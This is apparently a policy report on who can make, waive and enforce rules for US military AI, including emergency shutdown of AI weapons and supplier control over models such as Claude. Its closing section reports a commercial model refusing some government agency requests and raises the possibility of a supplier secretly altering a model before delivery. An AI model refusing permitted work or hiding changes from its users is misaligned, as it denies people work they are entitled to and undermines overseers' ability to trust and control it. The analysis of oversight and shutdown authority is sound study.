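The Department of War later announced that the platform had received a clean opinion from an independent examination covering November 2025 to June 2026. That examination concerned controls over financial reporting, so it does not resolve the inspector general's criticism of the non-financial systems that a targeting project is more likely to use.

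The services have begun to send their data through the platform. *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* (Harper, 2026) describes an order of 2 December that divides the Marines' data into 26 fields, each under a senior official who appoints "data stewards" to make approved data available. The order requires the Marines' main systems to connect to the War Data Platform and a Navy equivalent called Jupiter. Connecting a data source directly to any other platform requires a waiver. The Marines still decide which data is approved, but the CDAO's platform becomes one of the main ways others get it.

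### Whether sharing should be the default

Supporters of the new rule can cite wartime results. Stanley told Congress that the CDAO's tools had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. He was defending his own programmes, though, and better software and more staff may explain part of the gain. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, who criticises the platform's slow progress, also thinks the Pentagon needs usable military data. He told DefenseScoop that without it, the Pentagon relies on poorly organised local files and on commercial models with little training on war.

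A commander who refuses to share data saves herself trouble, but the refusal hurts people she may never meet, so units left to themselves will probably share too little. Requiring her to explain a refusal partly corrects this.

But many delays don't involve a refusal, and the seven-day rule would not help a soldier whose request has simply got stuck. In April the Army set up a task force to help soldiers reach data on other networks. Its deputy head said that problems that once took perhaps two months to solve now take days (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). The task force did this with a ticketing system, automation and a small staff.

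The main objection to the rule is that the office that wants the data also orders its release. The CDAO builds AI tools, runs the platform that stores the data and decides whether a request has a valid purpose. If a unit refuses, the case goes to Michael, who is the CDAO's superior and wants its projects to succeed. Michael's deputy signed the response that rejected most of the inspector general's recommendations. As with the Pace-Setting Projects, the deputy secretary is the only judge outside Michael's organisation. He sees a case only if Michael sends it to him or a service complains.

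Pooling also changes how much damage a breach can do. Suppose ten commands each keep one set of recordings, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing its set to an intruder. The Pentagon then loses an average of 0.2 sets a year (10 × 0.02), and if the break-ins are unrelated, it will almost never lose all ten at once. If it moves them to a better-guarded platform with a 1% chance of a breach each year, the average loss falls to 0.1 sets (0.01 × 10), but a single breach may expose all ten. The combined data can also reveal more than the separate sets, such as which stretches of water no ship was watching.

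The case for giving access to data is therefore stronger than the case for allowing training on it. If the CDAO wrongly gives an analyst access to the task force's video, it can limit the damage by withdrawing access. If it wrongly lets a company train a model on the video, and the model then spreads to forty other tools, someone has to find and replace every copy. The Pentagon could keep the seven-day rule for both but require an official outside Michael's organisation to give a second approval for training on classified data. The under secretary for intelligence and security would be an obvious choice.

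## Who can change or waive the rules

How firmly a rule on military AI binds the Pentagon depends on who made it and who can change it. Hegseth would only have to sign another memorandum to require a second approval before anyone trains a model on classified data. His successor could cancel that memorandum just as easily, but neither could cancel the Privacy Act.

### From statute to local procedure

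American rules on military AI form a rough hierarchy. A lower rule may add to a higher one but may not contradict it.

| Rule | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto | The duty to tell Congress about waivers of Directive 3000.09 |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security |
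| Pentagon directive | The secretary or deputy secretary | Directive 3000.09 |
| Secretary's memorandum | The secretary | The AI strategy of January 2026 |
| Instruction | The senior official in charge of the subject | The September 2026 instruction on software |
| Local procedure | The commander or head of the office | A test range's safety plan |

A directive and a secretary's memorandum both rest on the secretary's legal authority over the department, so Hegseth can use a memorandum to override a directive that his deputy signed. Directives are harder to change mainly because the offices they affect normally review a draft first. A memorandum can go out within days, sometimes too hastily. In November Hegseth had to issue a "corrected copy" of guidance on counter-drone weapons that he had recently unveiled, Vincent reported.

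Instructions can also take effect quickly. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, signed the September instruction on 31 August, according to Harper, and it took effect eight days later.

In his January strategy, Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all the department's existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The office can redraft its own guidance, but the secretary or his deputy would have to sign any change to Directive 3000.09.

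### Repeal, waiver, reinterpretation and neglect

The deputy secretary could repeal the senior review in Directive 3000.09 for all autonomous weapons, or waive it for a single weapon, such as one patrol boat, and leave it in force for the rest. The Pentagon must report either decision to Congress. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the notice of a waiver is due within 30 days, must be unclassified and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The Pentagon may put classified details in an annex.

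Officials can also reinterpret a rule, which changes its effect without changing its words. For example, some harbour-defence boats are exempt from the senior review only if an operator supervises them. Navy lawyers might decide that one sailor watching forty boats on a screen is supervising all of them. Congress would probably hear nothing, because the directive's text would not have changed. Reinterpretation can also make a rule stricter, as when officials insisted that a person must approve every shot, which the directive does not require.

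A rule can also stay in force while nobody enforces it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of Pentagon AI projects, including some for recognising targets. Officials told the auditors that projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The auditors can publish such findings but cannot order anyone to comply. Responsibility for neglect is also harder to assign than responsibility for a waiver, which an official has to grant. A team may skip a test simply because nobody asked for the results.

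### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Its aims are to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial models to military and intelligence work, make sure systems are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. The memorandum also limits what suppliers may do to systems the government depends on.

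Trump used it to repeal President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes a framework that banned some uses of AI and required agencies to assess and test high-impact systems before using them. Trump also ordered a new governance policy for national security systems, the government's military and intelligence computer systems. The budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of agencies that sets security rules for such systems, had 90 days to issue the policy. They were to keep it as close to the AI rules for civilian agencies as was appropriate.

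Hegseth had the same 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and a classified annex to the memorandum was due by then too. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. It is unclear whether the governance policy has come out, and outsiders may never learn about the annex. The memorandum sets no penalty for lateness and nobody can sue to enforce it, so it is mainly up to the president to press Hegseth.

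The 2023 directive stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it, so if the replacement is delayed, the patrol boat still needs the same approvals. The 2024 memorandum, however, stopped applying on 5 June. Until a new governance policy takes effect, agencies have to rely on their own rules and on whatever Congress has written into law.

Trump also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to revise their purchasing procedures so that they would get the newest models from several vendors faster. By the same date, they had to send the White House a joint strategy for managing AI risks for review. The strategy had to include basic security practices for every agency.

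The Pentagon must now review the directive every year. This lets it correct bad definitions sooner than it probably would otherwise, since ten years passed between the 2012 and 2023 texts. But frequent changes could disrupt programmes. A boat that takes five years to develop might face five versions of the rules, so the Pentagon will need to decide whether an approval under one version still counts under the next.

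### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth created the Barrier Removal Board in the Department of War's AI strategy and gave it the power to waive non-statutory requirements. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was to set it up. The board meets monthly and can also "escalate blockers for immediate resolution". In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth called it a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said it could take obstacles to the deputy secretary.

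The strategy lists what Hegseth meant by blockers: obstacles to data sharing, authorisations to operate, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". It does not name the board's members or explain how they reach a decision. It also does not require them to give reasons for a waiver, set an end date or tell Congress. No waiver by the board appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many requirements it has waived, if any.

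Many requirements come partly from statute. Federal law requires the Pentagon to protect its computer systems, but a Pentagon instruction sets the detailed steps for obtaining an authorisation to operate. The board could waive one of those steps for the harbour control room's targeting software, but not the Navy's legal duty to secure the software.

The board cannot waive two duties that Congress set in the defence authorisation act for 2026. A team led by the CDAO must finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. However, a major system is one with at least 500 users a year, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, so control-room software with thirty users might not have to be assessed.

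A law article, *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), argues that the board turns governance from a baseline into a negotiable exception. That describes the board's power fairly, but the Pentagon granted waivers long before the board existed, and waiving some of its rules is justified. A small team that has to repeat a security test already done on another network may have nobody but the board to complain to.

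The greater danger is that waivers accumulate. Suppose a targeting program goes through five independent checks, each of which catches half of all faults. About 3% of faults then reach the troops (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If the board waives one check in March and another in June, 12.5% do (0.5³ = 0.125), four times as many. Each waiver may look reasonable on its own, so the board would need to keep a list of the checks it has already waived for each system.

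### Whether the board can waive the senior review

Suppose the under secretary for policy vetoes the patrol boat, and the Navy's programme manager asks the board to waive the senior review. He could argue as follows:

1. The senior review comes from Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute.
2. The board may waive non-statutory requirements.
3. The board may therefore waive the senior review.

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report on how it uses the directive, but the reporting laws do not require the review itself.

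The second premise cannot be true without limits, because a presidential memorandum is not a statute either, and no Pentagon board can waive an order from the president. At most, Hegseth could have given the board the power to waive whatever he could waive himself. He could waive the senior review, so the question is whether he meant to give that power to a board under Michael.

There is a reasonable case that he did. His strategy is newer than the directive, and he outranks the deputy secretary who approved it. He named testing and certification as blockers, and the senior review is a policy that can delay fielding.

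On the other hand, under the directive only the deputy secretary can grant emergency waivers, and Michael can only request them. If his board could waive the review, he could grant the waiver himself, with or without an emergency. He would also gain power over fielding, where he currently has no vote. Lawyers usually presume that a general order leaves a specific rule intact unless the order clearly replaces that rule. The unclassified text of the strategy does not mention the directive.

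The programme manager's reading would also let the board waive more than he needs, including the legal review of new weapons, because that review rests on Pentagon rules too. Even the deputy secretary's emergency waiver leaves the legal review in place.

The more convincing reading is that the board should refer the patrol boat case to the deputy secretary, because it has express authority to escalate cases and he has express authority to grant waivers. No public ruling supports this interpretation, however. Hegseth could settle the question with one sentence, ideally in the overdue rewrite of the directive.

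If the board did waive the review, Congress might not be told promptly. The heading of the reporting law, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, refers to waivers "issued under" Pentagon guidance on autonomy in weapons. The board's lawyers might argue that it had acted under the AI strategy instead. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress must also cover weapons that received a waiver, so the committees should still find out, but perhaps a year later.

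### Congress's response

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Gallego asked how the new directive would keep autonomous weapons or AI targeting recommendations from causing attacks on American troops. He also asked what protected civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. Another question was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon team working on such weapons, had anyone dedicated to preventing civilian harm. A senator acting alone can embarrass the Pentagon with such a letter but cannot force it to answer or to delay the rewrite.

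The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI to have:

- human supervision and a way to intervene or stop the system;
- fail-safes that let people take manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

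The draft would require the Pentagon to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to the defense bill would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Kelly promoted the phrase to keep lethal decisions under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language, but the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*,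 Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the efforts in Congress but found important gaps in the protection of civilians.

The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon. Section 1513 in the House Armed Services Committee's text calls for an updated policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The Pentagon would have a year to write it, compared with Trump's 90 days, and would have to include procedures for identifying which people authorise, supervise and end each use of force. The House plan is usefully broader than Directive 3000.09. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it also covers software that recommends targets or supports operational planning, so it would apply to the harbour control room.

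None of this was law by 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says that it reported its bill on 16 June and that the House passed its own on 22 July. The committee's leaders released a negotiated text on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", which could affect the patrol boat. Negotiators often rewrite or drop committee proposals, so the June drafts show what each chamber wanted but may not match what Congress enacts.

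### Flexible rules and rules fixed in law

The best argument for leaving the rules to the Pentagon is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates. If a company releases a new model every two months, six versions appear between one annual defence act and the next. Mistakes in a statute also take longer to correct, and a single word can change which weapons a law covers. One bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention by an operator. Another bill in the same Congress, S. 4697, uses the words "identify, select, or engage". Read literally, the "or" would cover a gun that only identifies boats by itself and leaves an operator to choose the target and fire. The Pentagon could correct that kind of mistake in a directive within weeks.

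A rule that an official can change in a day barely restrains them. Trump cancelled the 2024 memorandum less than two years after Biden signed it. Hegseth could also quickly weaken the senior review, perhaps in the middle of a war, when the review is most inconvenient and mistakes are most likely to kill people. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) therefore calls for robust limits in the 2027 act.

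A statute does not guarantee compliance either. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the most advanced AI by 1 April 2026. By 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of whether it existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce the committee, so it may well have met the deadline, but the public had no way to check. To make a rule last, Congress has to ask for evidence of compliance and follow up.

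Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. Expiry suits technical requirements, such as how to test a targeting model. It is less suitable for rules on who must approve a weapon, who may waive that approval and who must be told, because the review requirement could lapse if Congress failed to agree on a renewal. These rules depend little on the latest model, so Congress could put them in permanent law and leave test methods and error rates to the directive.

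Permanent law would also settle the dispute over the Barrier Removal Board, which cannot waive a statute. But the deputy secretary could not waive one either unless Congress let him, and the Senate committee's draft does not directly address his existing emergency waiver. If Congress makes the senior review law, it should include that waiver in the act, with an expiry date. Otherwise, a navy under attack might have to wait for new legislation before it could use a weapon that the reviewers had not yet approved.

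## Who can order an emergency shutdown

Even an urgent waiver of the senior review takes hours or days, but if the patrol boat starts tracking a fishing vessel as an enemy, someone has to stop it within seconds. Someone else then has to decide whether the other boats of that type have the same fault.

### Five kinds of shutdown

People use "shutdown" for at least five different acts.

| Act | Who can usually order it | Technical means | Speed |
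|---|---|---|---|
| Abort one engagement | The operator, or a commander above her | A command that halts the attack or, with some missiles, aborts them in flight | Seconds |
| Switch off one machine | The operator or her unit's commander | A switch or a coded radio command | Seconds to minutes, if the link works |
| Ground a fleet | The service that owns the machines, or a combatant commander for those under her command | An order to every unit, perhaps with a software lock | Hours to days |
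| Withdraw software from a network | The network's authorising official | Administrators block access or remove the program | Minutes to hours, longer for copies on disconnected devices |
| Suspend a programme | The deputy secretary, or the office that runs the programme | A halt to contracts, deliveries and spending | Days to months |

Stopping more systems at once generally takes longer. The US military grounded all its Osprey aircraft in December 2023, a week after one crashed off Japan and killed eight people. It cleared them to fly again in March 2024.

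A narrow stop is quick but can leave the fault in place. If the operator aborts the attack on the fishing vessel, the boat may target another a minute later. If she switches the boat off, other boats keep running the same software. Suspending the programme may not help either, because the boats the Navy has already received stay in service. The Pentagon's new drone office can keep a system out of the field, but that is different from recalling one troops already use. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), Hegseth created the office by memo. He could therefore add a power of recall in the same way.

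The authorising official can withdraw acceptance of a program's security risk. Cyber Command, which defends the Pentagon's networks, can order disconnections on any of them. But it looks for intruders and malicious software, so it may miss a model that is secure but mistakes lorries for missile launchers.

### What the American rules require

The U.S. Department of Defense sets out three relevant requirements in Directive 3000.09:

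- AI in weapons must be "governable", one of the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Engineers must build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".
- The controls must give trained operators "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions, and must show them its status.
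- A weapon that cannot keep an attack within the intended time, area and other limits must end it or get further input from the operator.

Limits on when and where a weapon may fire do not prevent mistaken identity. A patrol boat could obey those limits and still fire on a fishing vessel by mistake, so a person has to notice the error.

All three requirements concern the ability to stop, but the directive does not name an official who must order a fleet-wide stop or specify how many wrong attacks should trigger one. Its monitoring rules come closest. The service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing, but the directive does not specify whether the weapon stays in use meanwhile. The CDAO also monitors the AI in weapons and advises the secretary about it.

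The White House did not publicly fill this gap in its June memorandum, NSPM-11. The memorandum calls for AI that is controllable, meaning people can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed". It also defines "AI incident response", from preparation and detection to recovery, but the public text never uses the term again and does not make anyone responsible for it, though the classified annex may. An international declaration on military AI, which 47 states had endorsed by November 2023, also calls for the ability to deactivate systems that misbehave. The declaration is not legally binding (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*), and the relevant measure names no official.

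Several officials may order a fleet-wide stop of AI weapons under their ordinary authority. No published American rule for AI weapons in general appears to require any of them to do so at a set point, although a particular weapon's safety instructions might. Where they don't, an official can wait another day for better evidence without breaking a rule.

The means to shut a system down must also be in place before an emergency. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. For example, if a targeting program cannot return to its previous version, a commander's order to roll it back will have no effect.

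### A model shared by three commands

Suppose the CDAO supplies the same targeting model to Central Command, European Command and Africa Command, which all use it to label vehicles in drone video. The model normally labels 1% of civilian vehicles as missile launchers. During a battle in the Middle East, a new version goes live and the figure rises to 6%.

An operator in Central Command checks 20 civilian vehicles in an hour and finds that the model has mislabelled one. She can reject that label and perhaps stop using the tool at her own desk. But she can't conclude much from one mistake, because even the old version had an 18% chance of making at least one in 20 (1 − 0.99²⁰), compared with 71% for the new one (1 − 0.94²⁰). She also has no way of knowing what operators elsewhere are seeing.

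A unit commander hears from five operators, who have checked 100 vehicles and found six of the model's mistakes, where he would have expected one. He can order the unit to ignore the model, but he cannot tell whether the software, dust on the cameras or a new enemy disguise caused them.

Crews may not know which of their tools are working. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which of the ship's identification functions were working. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that reports of failures had not moved properly up the chain of command.

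The head of Central Command can stop all her forces from using the model. She also knows best what they would lose, such as early warning of launchers near a particular base. She cannot give orders to the other two commands. Her staff would presumably warn them, but each commander would decide separately.

The authorising official can remove the model from her network. But her logs show no tampering, so she has no reason to act unless somebody tells her about the lorries. If the other commands use different networks, their officials have to make the same decision.

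The CDAO is best placed to detect the fault if it collects the operators' corrections. With 50 operators in each command, it would have 3,000 checked vehicles after an hour. The old version would have mislabelled about 30 of them and the new one about 180, a difference far too large to be chance. If the CDAO runs the software centrally, it can also restore the old version everywhere. But it commands no forces and may not know which units are depending on the new version. Its monitoring role under the directive may also not cover software that only labels vehicles.

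The secretary of defense is the lowest-ranking official with authority over all three commands. Operators receive about 150 extra wrong labels an hour while the problem is being reported up to him.

The Pentagon could fix this with little effort by explicitly requiring the CDAO's duty officer to restore the previous version for everyone, and tell the commands, if the combined error rate passes a set level. A combatant commander could keep the new version for her own forces if she had a reason to, and would be accountable for that choice. Going back to an older model is also much less dangerous than leaving operators without one.

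### Lost links and enemy interference

If the patrol boat loses its link to the shore, its operator cannot order it to stop or give it other input, so it has to follow instructions written beforehand. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits this sentence, but its definition of semi-autonomous weapons still rules this out. An autonomous boat may continue without a link as long as it stays within its approved limits.

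An automatic emergency response can fail if it depends on a person completing a manual step. In August 2021, a workstation locked up while the Air Force was flying an RQ-4B reconnaissance drone near Grand Forks, North Dakota, so the drone headed home on a preprogrammed route and crashed in a field. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* explains that the drone did not descend as planned because the pilot had failed to cut a ground communications link in time.

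As a simple safeguard, the boat can hold its fire if it receives no signal from shore for 30 seconds. At 15 metres a second, it travels 450 metres before the safeguard takes effect. But an enemy with a jammer can then stop the boat from firing in half a minute. A ten-minute limit makes jamming less useful, but a faulty boat could travel nine kilometres in that time and fire at whatever it meets. A boat that patrols among fishing vessels should probably have the short limit. One that protects a crewed destroyer from missiles might need to keep firing at them without a link.

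An enemy could also send the stop command, so the boat has to check a secret code before shutting down. Every remote off switch makes it harder to meet the White House memorandum's requirement that agencies ensure no adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The memorandum applies the same rule to companies.

Decoys are harder to deal with because the enemy does not need to break into anything. Suppose the shared model shuts down automatically after ten wrong labels in an hour. An enemy who learns this can park ten lorries disguised as launchers and shut it down for three commands. It would be better if reaching the threshold switched the commands back to the older model, or required operators to check every label, instead of causing a complete shutdown. The Pentagon should also keep the threshold secret.

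### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A shutdown can also leave troops undefended. Commanders took that risk during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after the US Army's Patriot air defence system had shot down two friendly aircraft.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how commanders changed the way crews used it.

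In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, most likely because of a power failure its crew could not see. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

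Commanders, whom Hawley does not name, then ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was apparently meant to give people time for a second look.

On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

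Press reports of Central Command's findings differ slightly on what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's account.

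After the second shooting the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight", as Hawley puts it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) says that the Army also no longer uses the system's automatic mode because of past friendly fire, though the system still has it.

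The Air Force's restriction did little harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The same order would have been far more dangerous in the 2026 war with Iran, when, according to FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), coalition forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks, or nearly 50 a day.

Commanders could instead have protected aircrews by grounding aircraft, but after the loss of the Tornado, American officials ruled out suspending air operations. "We cannot afford a pause," Major General Daniel Leaf of the US Air Force told CNN, as PBS (2003) reported. So the choice of what to stop depended on which mission mattered most at the time, and someone with a view of the whole campaign had to make it.

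The inquiries mostly blamed the system around the crews. The British board found that Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-seeking missiles were far too broad for the threat from Iraq, and that the rules of engagement did too little to protect friendly aircraft. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

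In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and the command centre had made the same mistake, and each took the others' reports as confirmation that it was right. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence that seemed clear to the board afterwards had not been clear at the time.

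The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it protected. But Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill somebody. The board recommended giving operators more control.

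Giving operators more control would not have been enough without better training. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information did not reach the operators' training. He quotes the Army board's view that the system was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The crews had the right and the means to stop an engagement, but they had learned to trust the computer.

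### Stopping and restarting

On Army firing ranges, anyone can call a ceasefire, but only the people in charge can lift it. This rule makes sense where an unnecessary stop wastes only a few minutes and a shot fired by mistake can kill someone, but in battle stopping unnecessarily can also get people killed.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that her weapon is faulty. If it is, using it for another hour will do 10 units of harm, so the expected harm from continuing is 2 units (0.2 × 10). On a quiet night, an hour without the weapon might do 1 unit of harm, so she should stop it. During a missile attack, an hour without it might do 5, so she should keep it running and watch it closely.

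The operator can usually best judge whether the weapon is faulty, and her commander what the unit loses without it. Any member of the crew should be able to stop a single engagement or machine, because the loss is usually small and there is no time to ask. Anyone should be able to raise the alarm about a whole fleet or a shared model, but a named officer on duty should have to decide within minutes whether to shut it down.

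Restarting is usually less urgent than shutting down, which is a good reason to require more senior approval. The F/A-18 was shot down during a restart, when the tactical director made the launchers ready without realising that they would fire. A general who did not know which mode the batteries were in could have made the same mistake. Whoever orders a restart should therefore state exactly what the system will do once it is on, such as "launchers ready, semi-automatic, no shot without my permission". Except in an emergency, someone should also explain the fault before the restart.

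People will hesitate to order a shutdown if restarting is too difficult. A lieutenant who knows she will have to wait twelve hours for a general to approve a restart may leave a suspicious weapon running. The rank required to approve a restart should rise with the number of machines involved, and an officer who can give that approval should always be on duty.

Directive 3000.09 has no rule on returning a grounded weapon to service, and this discourages fixing it. If the Navy grounds its patrol boats and then sends them out again unchanged, the directive requires no new approval, but if engineers fix the fault by substantially changing the targeting algorithm, the boats may need two new senior reviews. In a war, a programme manager would be tempted to call the shooting a freak accident and leave the software alone. The Pentagon could remove much of that temptation by suspending a weapon's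 fielding approval whenever a service grounds the whole fleet over a targeting problem. The boats would then need new approval from the three reviewers, or a waiver from the deputy secretary, whether or not the engineers had changed anything.

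## Whether a supplier may restrict or switch off a military AI system

The company that wrote the patrol boat's software might want to limit the use of that software or withdraw it if it discovers a fault before the Navy does, or if it objects to how the Navy plans to use the boat. In 2026 the Pentagon fought over such limits with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

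### What a supplier can control

A supplier can restrict a military customer in four main ways:

- a contractual limit, in which the customer promises not to use the software for certain purposes;
- a refusal to sell, which may cover a first contract, a renewal or the next version;
- built-in refusals, which the company trains into the model so that it declines certain requests, such as help with making a chemical weapon;
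- technical control, meaning the ability to alter the model or switch it off while the customer is using it.

A closed military network has no link to the supplier, so some of these powers disappear once the model is running there.

| Power | Model on the supplier's own servers | Copy on a closed military network |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual limit | The supplier can look for breaches and suspend the account | The limit still binds the customer, but the supplier cannot see or stop a breach |
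| Refusal to sell | The supplier can end the service when the contract allows | The supplier can withhold later versions, but the copy it has delivered still works |
| Built-in refusals | They apply, and the supplier can change them at any time | They still apply, until the customer retrains or replaces the model |
| Technical control | The supplier can alter or stop the model within minutes | The supplier has none, unless it kept a way in |

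The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the clearest public account of such a network. Once Anthropic hands its model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read what users ask it. The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

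Built-in refusals are a more realistic worry. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The national security version, Claude Gov, has no monitoring tool that can intervene, but its training could still cause it to refuse requests.

A supplier could also secretly change a model before delivering it, as government lawyers feared Anthropic might. Testing may not reveal the change. If a new version refuses one targeting request in 1,000, a team that runs 300 test cases has a 74% chance of seeing no refusals (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Hegseth's order to make new models available within 30 days leaves less time for testing, so the Pentagon has to rely more on the supplier's good faith. This problem applies to every supplier, though, and the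 government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms eventually allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

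That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the request a general policy in the Department of War's AI strategy. The strategy gave the under secretary for acquisition until 8 July to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

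Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid anything the law allows. The government is usually the first to judge what the law allows, and American law does not ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 would still bind Pentagon officials, but if Hegseth weakened it, the supplier would have no contractual limit of its own.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI could do things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

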